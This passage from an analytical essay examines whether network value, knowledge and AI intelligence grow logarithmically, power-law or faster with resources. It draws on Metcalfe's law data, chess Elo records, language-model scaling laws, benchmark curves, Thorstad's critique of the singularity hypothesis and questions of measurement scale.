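Data from real companies have mostly supported Metcalfe's law instead, in which a network's value grows as n², the square of its number of users. Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues applied a quadratic relation to European statistics on how people turn access to information into economic value in *Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law* (2013). Metcalfe showed the same year that Facebook's annual revenue fitted the square of its number of users. Zhang, Liu and Xu then compared four rules in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (2015), and n² fitted both companies by far the best.

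With more years of data, even n² grew too slowly to fit. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, measured a network's size by its monthly active users and its value by the company's revenue. The table gives each rule's typical error as a percentage of the range of revenues.

| Value proportional to | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
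|---|---|---|
| n | 14.84 | 16.85 |
| n log n | 14.32 | 16.43 |
| n² | 5.65 | 10.91 |
| n³ | 2.55 | 8.48 |
| n⁴ | 6.79 | 7.73 |

The n log n law does so badly because it implies that revenue per user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. Facebook grew from 1.23 billion users in 2013 to 2.80 billion in 2020, which should have raised revenue per user by about 4%. It actually rose from $6.40 to $30.70.

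But revenue is a poor measure of what a network is worth to its users. Facebook earned almost all of its revenue from advertising, and it may simply have become better at selling advertising as it gained users. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that revenue per user can rise for reasons other than size. For example, Tencent's revenue grew in 2019 while its user numbers fell slightly. When they excluded the revenue Tencent earned from unrelated services, the cube law still fitted better than n log n, with an error of 4.74% against 10.71%. For two smaller networks, the best fit changed over time. It was n log n for LinkedIn in the earlier periods they examined and for Weibo in the earliest, and n² for both afterwards.

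These studies do not support Kurzweil's n log n, and taken at face value they favour a rule that would produce a blow-up. The rise in revenue per user is still compatible with n log n as a description of usefulness, which none of the company studies measured directly.

### Does knowledge behave like a network?

Even if a network of n people is worth n log n, Kurzweil still has to explain why the same rule should govern the growth of knowledge. In a network, n is the number of people who benefit and log n is the benefit to each. Kurzweil expects a database's value to a user to rise with the logarithm of its size too, which is plausible because people look up the most useful entries first. But a larger database does not automatically have more users, so the factor n remains unexplained.

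Suppose a fixed number of researchers use a growing stock of knowledge W, and each works at a speed proportional to log W. Then W' is proportional to log W, and W grows only slightly faster than a straight line, roughly as t log t. For W' to be proportional to W log W instead, the number of researchers has to grow in proportion to W. Computers could serve as the added researchers if their number grew that fast, but Kurzweil's network argument doesn't establish that it would.

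In his equation, Kurzweil also equates the usefulness of the internet to its present users with the rate at which they add to knowledge, but these are different quantities.

Research on scientific knowledge does not settle which equation is right. *Revisiting Network Value* (2023) proposes a "sublinear knowledge law" for networks of papers that cite one another, in which knowledge grows less than in proportion to the size of the network. This would place knowledge below Kurzweil's n log n. Zhang and Xu mention a hypothesis by Weis and Jacobson that the value of research starts to rise faster than the number of funded projects as the connections between projects multiply, which could place knowledge above n log n.

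### The finite world and the record

Kurzweil had another reason to prefer a double exponential. Matter and energy are apparently finite, and he found it hard to imagine how they could yield infinite knowledge. This argument rules out a literal infinity, but it isn't a reason to prefer the double exponential, which also eventually exceeds any finite limit.

One of the physical limits Sandberg cites is about 10^43 bits of information for an object of one kilogram and one metre. A device that holds 10^13 bits, about a terabyte, could improve by a factor of 10^30 before reaching it. With the three matched laws that start at 2% a year, the hyperbola reaches this limit in just under 50 years, the double exponential in about 212 and the exponential in about 3,450. Spreading into space would not let any of the three laws continue indefinitely, because the reachable volume grows at most with the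 cube of time. Physical limits give no reason to think that the hyperbola fails before the other two laws have begun to differ from it.

Kurzweil suggested that the historical record might be enough to justify a double exponential, and he ruled out faster growth only tentatively. The record could not have supported a firmer conclusion. Moravec had pointed out in 1999 that a curve heading for a singularity might be mistaken for an exponential for a while, and such a curve is even harder to distinguish from a double exponential.

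Sandberg's survey covers the exchange alongside many other models, including Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI research and several from growth economics. Sandberg regards Moravec's results as essentially the economists' finding that knowledge blows up when its growth law has an exponent above 1. He is not surprised that so many models produce radical growth, since even small increasing returns tend to produce it. He considers it more important whether models that closely match reality behave this way, and the network argument does not show that they do.

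The logarithm can also arise without any claim about networks, while keeping Moravec's assumption that the effects of innovations multiply. If V = e^W, the growth rate of speed, V'/V, equals W', the rate of discovery. This resembles the premise that technology's growth rate is proportional to intelligence. Moravec set W' equal to V, so a computer running a thousand times faster discovers a thousand times as much. If discovery rises only with the logarithm of computing speed, we again get f' = f log f. This version depends on how much more a mind can discover when it has more computing power.

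## The claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this claim in February 2025. The first of his *Three Observations* on the economics of AI is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The main resources he names are the computing used to train the model (training compute), the training data, and the computing used to run the model (inference compute).

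For a single resource C, with the others held constant, the claim is

I = a + b log₁₀ C

where b is the amount of intelligence that each tenfold increase in C adds. Raising a training budget from $1 million to $10 million would therefore add as much as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. The gains never stop, but each costs ten times as much as the one before. Altman emphasises the first half of this, writing that developers can apparently spend any amount and get continuous, predictable gains. Critics emphasise the second half.

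Altman does not say how the three resources combine. If the logarithm applies to their product, ten times the training compute and ten times the inference compute each raise intelligence by the same amount. If it applies to their total cost, a tenfold increase in the resource with the smallest share of that cost adds very little. He also does not say whether methods stay the same as resources grow, which affects how to read the evidence. Some studies give one method more resources and measure the result. Others compare machines and programs from different years, so their results also reflect improvements in methods across the field.

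### Chess ratings against computing power

The longest record comes from computer chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the ratings and computing power of 31 programs, from one that ran on an IBM mainframe in 1957 to an entrant in the 2019 computer championship. Computing power rose by a factor of about 10⁸ over that time. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results and is itself logarithmic in the odds of winning. A player who scores 75% against a group of opponents performs about 200 points above their average rating.

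Chess has an obvious mechanism for logarithmic returns, because a program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If each turn offers ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. A hundred times more computing therefore lets the program look two turns further ahead. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses the same reasoning to explain why the ratings of the best programs had risen so steadily since the 1960s.

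Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computing power in four other domains too.

| Domain | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% (all forecast lengths) |
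| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The protein result is based on only five systems. BP's figure excludes the downward trend that came as easier wells ran out. It cannot hold for long, since three tenfold increases would raise the success rate by more than 100 percentage points. The weather result is also limited, because the three-day forecast error was 3.0 degrees in 2017 and nine more tenfold increases would bring it to zero. A logarithm can describe these quantities only over a limited range. Chess ratings have more room to rise, so they are better evidence for a logarithmic relationship that continues.

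The regressions cannot separate the effect of faster machines from that of better programs, because both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues instead base their causal claim on experiments within each field. The American weather agency, for example, tests whether a longer computation gives a better forecast before it buys a larger computer. For chess, they quote an estimate from the team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The team expected each tenfold increase in machine speed to add 200 Elo points, a figure that comes close to isolating the effect of hardware.

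That is not far below the field-wide 242, but better programs may still have contributed a lot. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

### The power law for prediction error

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers found that the loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and they call the resulting formulas scaling laws. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out the usual form:

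L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is a floor that no amount of training removes, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several suitable words a writer will choose. Training compute C is about 6ND. Choosing the best combination of N and D for each level of compute gives

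L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, whereas under a logarithmic law it would remove the same amount. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the first tenfold increase lowers a loss of 6 by 0.65, to 5.35, and the second lowers it by 0.58, to 4.77.

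Those numbers match the first large study of scaling, which OpenAI published in 2020. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), released by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord used that study to show how slow the improvement is. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

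Other estimates of the compute needed to halve the error are very different. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use the 2022 Chinchilla study to estimate that it takes about 90 times as much. Lu's illustrations use κ = 0.063, which implies about 60,000 times. The factor is 2^(1/κ), so a modest change in κ changes it greatly. The estimates also refer to different errors, since Ord halves the whole loss, while Fogelson and colleagues halve only the part above the floor.

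For example, suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.1. Training with 90 times the compute halves the excess from 0.4 to 0.2, which brings the loss to 1.9. The next 90-fold increase brings it to 1.8, and the one after that to 1.75. On Fogelson's measure the error halves each time, though 729,000 times the compute has reduced the total loss by only a sixth. On Ord's measure, the loss could never halve, because half of 2.1 is below the floor. Ord notices that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and calls this even worse scaling. A floor alone would produce such a bend, so it is not clear that the models are learning less than a power law predicts.

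Altman cites the scaling laws to support his claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, but those are power laws, not logarithms. They match his claim if intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of the error above the floor, a definition the laws don't require, because the logarithm of a power law is linear in log C.

### Why test scores look logarithmic

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are closer to what most people mean by intelligence than the loss is. These scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord's main example is a pair of charts that OpenAI released with its o1 model in 2024. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plots it against the compute used in training, and the other against the compute used while answering. The training was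 reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In both charts, compute is on a logarithmic axis and the points lie close to a straight line.

Ord points out that such a line means equal gains require exponentially more resources, which in computer science is usually a sign of a brute-force approach. The chart is good evidence for Altman's claim in one respect, because it follows a single system as its resources grow. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten.

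Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for this ceiling. They gathered the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Instead of the score y, they used its log-odds, log(y/(1 − y)), which have no upper limit. They also controlled for release period and developer, to compare models made with similar methods. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

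One column of the table applies that figure to a model that starts with a score of 20%. The other shows the loss from Ord's example, which is a separate case.

| Training compute | Loss under a power law with exponent 0.05 | Test score when each tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 20% |
| 10 | 5.35 | 36% |
| 100 | 4.77 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 3.79 | 85% |
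| 100,000 | 3.37 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.01 | 97% |

The log-odds rise by exactly the same amount with each tenfold increase, but the score does not. Up to a score of 73%, each increase adds between 15 and 20 percentage points. A logarithm fits those rows reasonably well, but it would predict a score above 100% two rows later. Someone who saw only the last three rows might conclude that the models had stopped improving. On any test with a fixed set of questions, the curve flattens like this near the maximum score, whatever is happening to the underlying ability.

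Fogelson and colleagues, extending earlier work by Schaeffer, show how a power law for the loss can produce this S-shape. If a model's average loss per token is L, it gets each token right with a probability of about e^(−L), so an answer that needs T correct tokens succeeds with a probability of about e^(−LT). For a 100-token answer and a loss that is 0.01 per token above the floor, the chance of success is e^(−1), or 37%. Raising compute 90-fold halves this loss and raises the chance to 61%, and further 90-fold increases raise it to 78%, 88% and 94%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz curve, which biologists also use to model tumour growth.

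Near the ceiling, the error rate in this example roughly halves with each 90-fold increase in compute. One can therefore keep a logarithmic law by counting halvings of the error instead of points on the test, much as engineers count "nines" of reliability. At this rate, going from 99% to 99.9% would take about three million times the compute.

The derivation treats every token as an independent draw, but the tokens in real answers depend on one another. Mertens and colleagues assumed, following earlier studies, that log-odds rise linearly with log compute, so their 0.79 is the slope of that line and does not test whether another curve would fit better. In their data, models at the 95th percentile of training compute used about 1,300 times as much as models at the 5th. Over that range, a small power of compute such as C^0.01 would fit the scores about as well as a logarithm, but it would make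 the growth law blow up.

### A broad index of capability

A single test covers a narrow range of difficulty, and developers may have trained their models with that test in mind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its method, also used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits these values to all the scores at once. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as its capability increases, and is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because hard benchmarks can still distinguish between models that get top scores on easy ones, the scale covers a much wider range than any single test.

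The procedure uses no information about compute, so it doesn't assume any relation between the index and compute. Fogelson and colleagues report that the index correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute. This is probably the best support for Altman's claim as a statement about general ability. However, the evidence is about the whole field, where the models with the most compute are mostly also the newest and have better algorithms and data. Each model's index reflects the combined effect of all three.

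Individual models can also fall far from the trend. GPT-4.5, which had the top MMLU-Pro score in the last period that Mertens and colleagues studied, has a capability of 2.09 on this scale. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model that reasons at length before it answers, reaches 2.16 on its highest setting.

Mertens and colleagues measured this scatter. Training compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Compute matters more among the top-scoring models, because their training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which outweighed the other factors. It accounts for 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of that of the best late one. A logarithm describes the average effect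 of very large increases in compute well, but it predicts poorly how two models with similar budgets will compare.

### More computing while the model answers

Inference compute is the cleanest case of one system with varying resources, since the trained model stays the same. The returns seem to diminish faster here than a logarithm would imply. In a common technique, a model attempts a problem k times and a checker picks out any correct answer. Fogelson and colleagues describe a formula that often fits the share of problems solved:

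log(share solved) = a k^b, with a and b both negative

If a is −1.6 and b is −0.5, one attempt solves 20% of the problems, ten attempts solve 60%, a hundred solve 85% and a thousand solve 95%. The gain per tenfold increase in attempts falls from 40 percentage points to 25 and then to 10.

The 100% ceiling again explains part of this, but returns also diminish on measures without a ceiling. In 2021, Andy Jones found that Elo ratings in board games such as Hex rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute but eventually stopped rising with inference compute. Fogelson and colleagues also cite Ord's later analysis of the time horizon used by the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It has no upper limit in principle, yet Ord found sharply diminishing returns from using more inference compute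 on each task.

Altman's formula treats training and inference compute alike. If intelligence levels off as a model runs for longer on a problem, faster computers help mainly by allowing larger training runs or more copies of a model. A feedback loop in which a fixed AI system runs on better hardware would then be weaker than f' = f log f.

### What better algorithms change

The chess program on the 1994 computer illustrates a general objection to the claim, which is that better algorithms can raise intelligence without more resources. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field made training compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods of their data. At the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score (15%, after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI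 falls about tenfold every year. Combined with his first, it implies that a constant budget buys the same increase in intelligence each year.

Whether this contradicts the logarithmic claim depends on what counts as a resource. Lu separates "logical compute", the work that a standard version of the model would require, from the energy, time and equipment that developers actually use. Efficiency is the ratio of logical compute to those resources, and it improves with better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better software. Scaling laws apply to logical compute, and rising efficiency reduces the resources needed for each unit of it. In Lu's model, halving the excess loss at constant power would take about 60,000 years if efficiency never improved, but only about 29 years if it doubled every two years.

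The growth law f' = f log f can account for better algorithms in the same way, if f stands for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An improved algorithm then raises f just as a larger computer does. If f measured only hardware, better algorithms could raise intelligence while f stayed constant, and I = log f would be false.

This works only if better algorithms act as a multiplier, as Ord assumes. He cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. He thinks these improvements lower the constant in front of the scaling law without changing its shape, so further progress still requires exponentially more compute. But Fogelson and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others finding that much algorithmic progress raises the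 exponent, and so helps large training runs more than small ones. Raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 would reduce the increase in compute needed to halve the loss from about a millionfold to about 100,000-fold.

If Gundlach and his co-authors are right, the gain b from each tenfold increase in compute rises as technology improves. If b rose in proportion to log f, for example, intelligence would be proportional to (log f)² and the growth law would become f' = f (log f)², which reaches infinity in finite time. No one has yet shown that b rises in this way over a long period. Still, the evidence for logarithmic returns with a fixed method does not establish logarithmic returns for a loop that keeps improving the method.

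### Brain size and human evolution

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains an older argument against the claim. He describes a position he calls the "intelligence fizzle", on which most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for linear gains. An AI that invests work w in improving itself would then get back log(w). Reinvesting this gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly any larger, and the sequence soon settles at a fixed value. If w is a million, the first and second returns are both 13.8155 to four decimal places. On this view, millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve only logarithmically more than one.

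Yudkowsky replies that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans are far more capable. Evolution produced the difference through this growth and five million years of improvements to the brain's algorithms, without needing a hundredfold increase in brain size. He takes this as evidence against models in which linear gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, which would rule out an intelligence explosion.

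His second argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, and more thinking brought little further advantage, evolution would have kept the level of thinking constant and shrunk the brain. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have raised the value of additional brain tissue. Economists know the same effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

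Yudkowsky also considers how long evolution took. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although one might expect it to if each further gain required ten times the effort. He calls this comparison greatly oversimplified. Selection may have focused increasingly on intelligence, so that equal periods of time contained unequal amounts of selection. He finds this extremely plausible but argues that stronger selection can speed up evolution only so far. A mutation that helps only in combination with another gains little until the other is common, so evolution has to build complex machinery in sequence. For this reason he isn't surprised that human brains still look mostly like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Brain size grew somewhat faster over time, which he considers compatible with returns that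 are linear in the total amount of selection.

These arguments count against the fizzle more than against a logarithm. A logarithmic law doesn't specify how much each tenfold increase is worth. A fourfold increase in brain size is 0.6 of a tenfold step, which in chess would be worth about 146 Elo points, and better algorithms could account for the rest of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks that most of that gap is almost certainly algorithmic. He concedes that the comparison reveals very little about the returns to larger brains when the algorithms stay the same, which is what Altman's formula describes. In human evolution, as in the chess record, hardware and methods improved together.

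### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The reasons include physical constraints and bottlenecks, and two concern diminishing returns. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that intelligence grows less than in proportion to computing power.

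For the second, he relies on the five domains that Thompson and colleagues studied, where exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains. He also argues from Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He asks anyone who accepts it to explain what they mean by "intelligence" and why so large an increase has not brought the powers that advocates of the hypothesis predict.

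Thorstad also considers the scaling laws for language models, which are power laws that fall short even of the proportionality that the philosopher David Chalmers needs for his version of the argument. Chalmers proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and compared what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Turing's talent for design is not the same as intelligence, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design computers.

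Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and writes that no one has. METR's time horizon, which became prominent after his paper appeared, is a candidate. Fogelson and colleagues report that it has grown exponentially over time. They also report that analyses relate it to training compute by a power law, although those analyses estimated some of the data from benchmark scores. Thorstad could object that task length is not a measure of intelligence, but the Elo ratings and drilling success he uses as evidence aren't obviously measures of intelligence either.

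He correctly writes that if intelligence rises less than proportionally with computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence requires faster than exponential growth in capacity, and he treats this as a serious obstacle. Under f' = f log f, however, the feedback loop makes resources grow that fast, and intelligence grows exponentially. Logarithmic returns therefore don't rule out accelerating technology, provided that technology's growth rate is proportional to intelligence. Intelligence itself would grow hyperbolically only if technology's growth rate rose with the square of intelligence, and neither Altman's formula nor the premise behind the two growth laws gives any reason to expect that.

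Physical limits give Thorstad a stronger argument. He notes that some advocates expect machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Suppose that a human-level system uses 10²⁰ times the resources at which the logarithm is zero, and that physics allows resources to grow by another factor of 10³⁰. Intelligence, measured as the base-10 logarithm of resources, could then rise from 20 to 50, a factor of 2.5. If this measure is right, a hundredfold increase would be impossible however fast resources grew, although a mind at 50 might still be able to do things that no mind at 20 can.

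## What scale intelligence is measured on

In the last example, intelligence rose from 20 to 50 while resources grew by a factor of 10³⁰. Someone who measured intelligence by resources would rank the same machines in the same order, but would call the best of them 10³⁰ times as intelligent as a human. Ranking systems from weaker to stronger doesn't determine how far apart they are. If intelligence appears to grow with the logarithm of resources, the logarithm may come from the scale chosen to measure intelligence.

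### Order, distance and zero

Two forecasts that rank minds in the same order can differ greatly if they assume different distances between them. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein. If the four are equally spaced, an AI that reaches the mouse's level in 2020 and the chimpanzee's in 2030 should reach the average person's in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. But by number of neurons, or by the amount of evolution required, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between the average person and Einstein is trivial, so an AI might go from the average person's level to Einstein's in a day.

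Measurement theorists classify scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this classification to AI. An ordinal scale records only order, so any formula that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences also have meaning, and we may change only the unit and the zero point. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, has a true zero, so we may change only the unit. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C raises the temperature by 3.5%, from 283 to 293 kelvin, even though the Celsius number doubles.

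Altman's formula, I = a + b log C, needs at least an interval scale, because it compares differences in intelligence. The premise that technology's growth rate is proportional to intelligence needs a ratio scale, because doubling intelligence has to double the growth rate. If we know intelligence only up to an added constant, then c in f' = k f log(f/c) is unknown, and so is the speed at which growth accelerates.

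Economists have run into the same problem with school tests. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, studied the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children, which appeared to grow from kindergarten through third grade. Plausible changes of scale that kept the children in the same order reversed that growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in another. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down also compare differences on a scale at different times, so the same objection applies.

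Some researchers want ratio scales for AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that these make more sense for machines than for people, because we can reduce a machine's computing to nothing, which gives a true zero. Its own ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, though, and intending a 4 to mean twice as much as a 2 isn't enough to make them a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rates each question by how much it takes a reference language model to describe it, and suggests a way to test whether the result is a ratio scale. If it is, changing the reference model should multiply every system's ability by the same factor, without adding a constant. The paper offers only a preliminary check on twelve systems, and leaves the comparison with the logarithm of compute to future work.

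### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Chess has better information about distances than most fields, because players compete directly. The Elo system gives each player a rating R, chosen so that player A's expected score against player B is

1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If we define a player's strength as S = 10^(R/400), the expected score becomes S_A/(S_A + S_B), and the ratio of the two strengths gives the odds. Elo is therefore a logarithm of strength. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points makes a player ten times as likely to win, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, and a lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1.

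Felten put the historical progress of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year, or 1,500 points over thirty years. At that rate, a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by about a third every year, or roughly 5,600-fold over the whole period. Progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and both descriptions predict the same game results.

In an earlier post, from January 2018, Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill. He used the straight line in Elo ratings as an example of exponentially better computers and algorithms bringing only linear gains in performance. Readers objected that the gains were really exponential. He replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that an exponential version of the rating, which he named "ExpElo", was mathematically just as good. We can turn any linear record into an exponential one in this way, or the reverse. Felten still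 preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into 200-point classes.

That argument is not very strong. According to the University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the federation already had 200-point classes under a rougher system that Kenneth Harkness devised in 1950. Elo chose the number 400 so that a lead of one class would mean an expected score of about 75%. The classes show that equal steps in Elo are convenient for grouping human players, but not how much a stronger program would contribute to anything outside chess.

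One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that levels of intelligence can only be ranked, so every numerical measure is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. He may have conceded too much about chess. If A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 10 to 1 against C, the Elo formula predicts odds of 100 to 1 for A against C. We couldn't predict this from a ranking alone. To the extent that real games confirm the prediction, we can tell which steps in skill are equal, though we can still express those steps as differences or as ratios.

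Felten also expected progress to stop soon on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and a game lasts fifty moves. Against a perfect player, it makes a mistake in about half its games and at least draws the others. It therefore scores at least 25%, which puts it no more than about 200 points below the highest possible rating. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that suggested a maximum of around 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. Changing the scale cannot remove such a limit, because any limit on strength also limits its logarithm.

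### Percentages, log-odds and task lengths

Error rates can also be measured on different scales. Suppose that an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute it works, and that its time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Time horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 10 hours | 93.3% | 2.6 |
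| 2 | 100 hours | 99.3% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 hours | 99.93% | 7.3 |

The time horizon grows exponentially and the log-odds rise almost in a straight line, while the percentage barely changes after the first year. How the percentage changes also depends on the length of the test task. On a thousand-hour task, the same system would score almost zero in years 0 and 1, 0.1% in year 2 and 50% in year 3, which would look like a sudden breakthrough.

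In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten measured progress by the value of correct decisions. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a wrong answer is worth nothing, and people are wrong 10% of the time. An AI whose error rate halves every year adds nothing until it matches people. It then raises the value of a decision from 90 cents to 95 in one year and to 97.5 the next. The error rate keeps falling exponentially, but value levels off as it approaches its $1 maximum. Felten allows that better answers might also make other tasks possible, which his model leaves out.

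### What survives a change of scale

If A is one measure of a system's ability and B = log A is another, then dividing the growth law for A by A gives the growth law for B, as with the substitution u = log f.

| Law for A | Law for B | Growth of A | Growth of B | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A' = A | B' = 1 | exponential | linear | neither |
| A' = A log A | B' = B | double exponential | exponential | neither |
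| A' = A² | B' = e^B | hyperbolic | −log(t* − t) | both, at t* |

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale, as the second row shows. Even whether growth speeds up or slows down can depend on the scale. In Ord's example, a score accelerates on one scale, where it rises as t¹⁰, but decelerates on the logarithm of that scale, where it rises as 10 log t.

Blow-up is more robust, because A becomes infinite exactly when its logarithm does. Ord calls two measures "similar" when either one growing without bound implies that the other does too, and blow-up in one similar measure always means blow-up in the other. (He also describes the law for B as a slower-growing function than the law for A. That is correct for A log A but not for A², since e^B outgrows B². His result doesn't depend on it.)

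*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, a 2025 preprint, removes the ambiguity by adopting one standard scale and allowing changes only to its unit and zero point. This is stricter than the question of blow-up requires, since a logarithmic change of scale would not affect the answer either.

The choice of scale can still mislead anyone trying to detect a blow-up from measurements. Under A' = A^1.1, the relative growth rate of A rises from the start. The relative growth rate of B = log A falls by about three quarters as A goes from 2.7 to 22,000, then rises. A researcher who tracked B would see slower-than-exponential growth over most of the record, although both measures reach infinity on the same date.

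Any growth law looks like steady progress if we measure each level of A by the time needed to reach it. This measure has no upper limit under A' = A log A, but under A' = A² it never exceeds t*, the time at which A becomes infinite. Turning a blow-up into a straight line therefore requires squeezing an infinite range into a finite one, and the new measure is then no longer similar to the original.

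### Measures that go to infinity harmlessly

Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system makes 0.5 mistakes an hour today and this rate falls by 0.1 every year.

| Year | Mistakes per hour | Mean time between failures | Chance of an hour without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 hours | 67% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.3 hours | 74% |
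| 3 | 0.2 | 5 hours | 82% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 hours | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The mean time between failures follows f' = 0.1 f² exactly and becomes infinite in year 5. This is possible because it only means that the system stops making mistakes that year. If the error rate fell exponentially instead, as Felten assumes, it would never reach zero, and the mean time between failures would grow exponentially but always remain finite.

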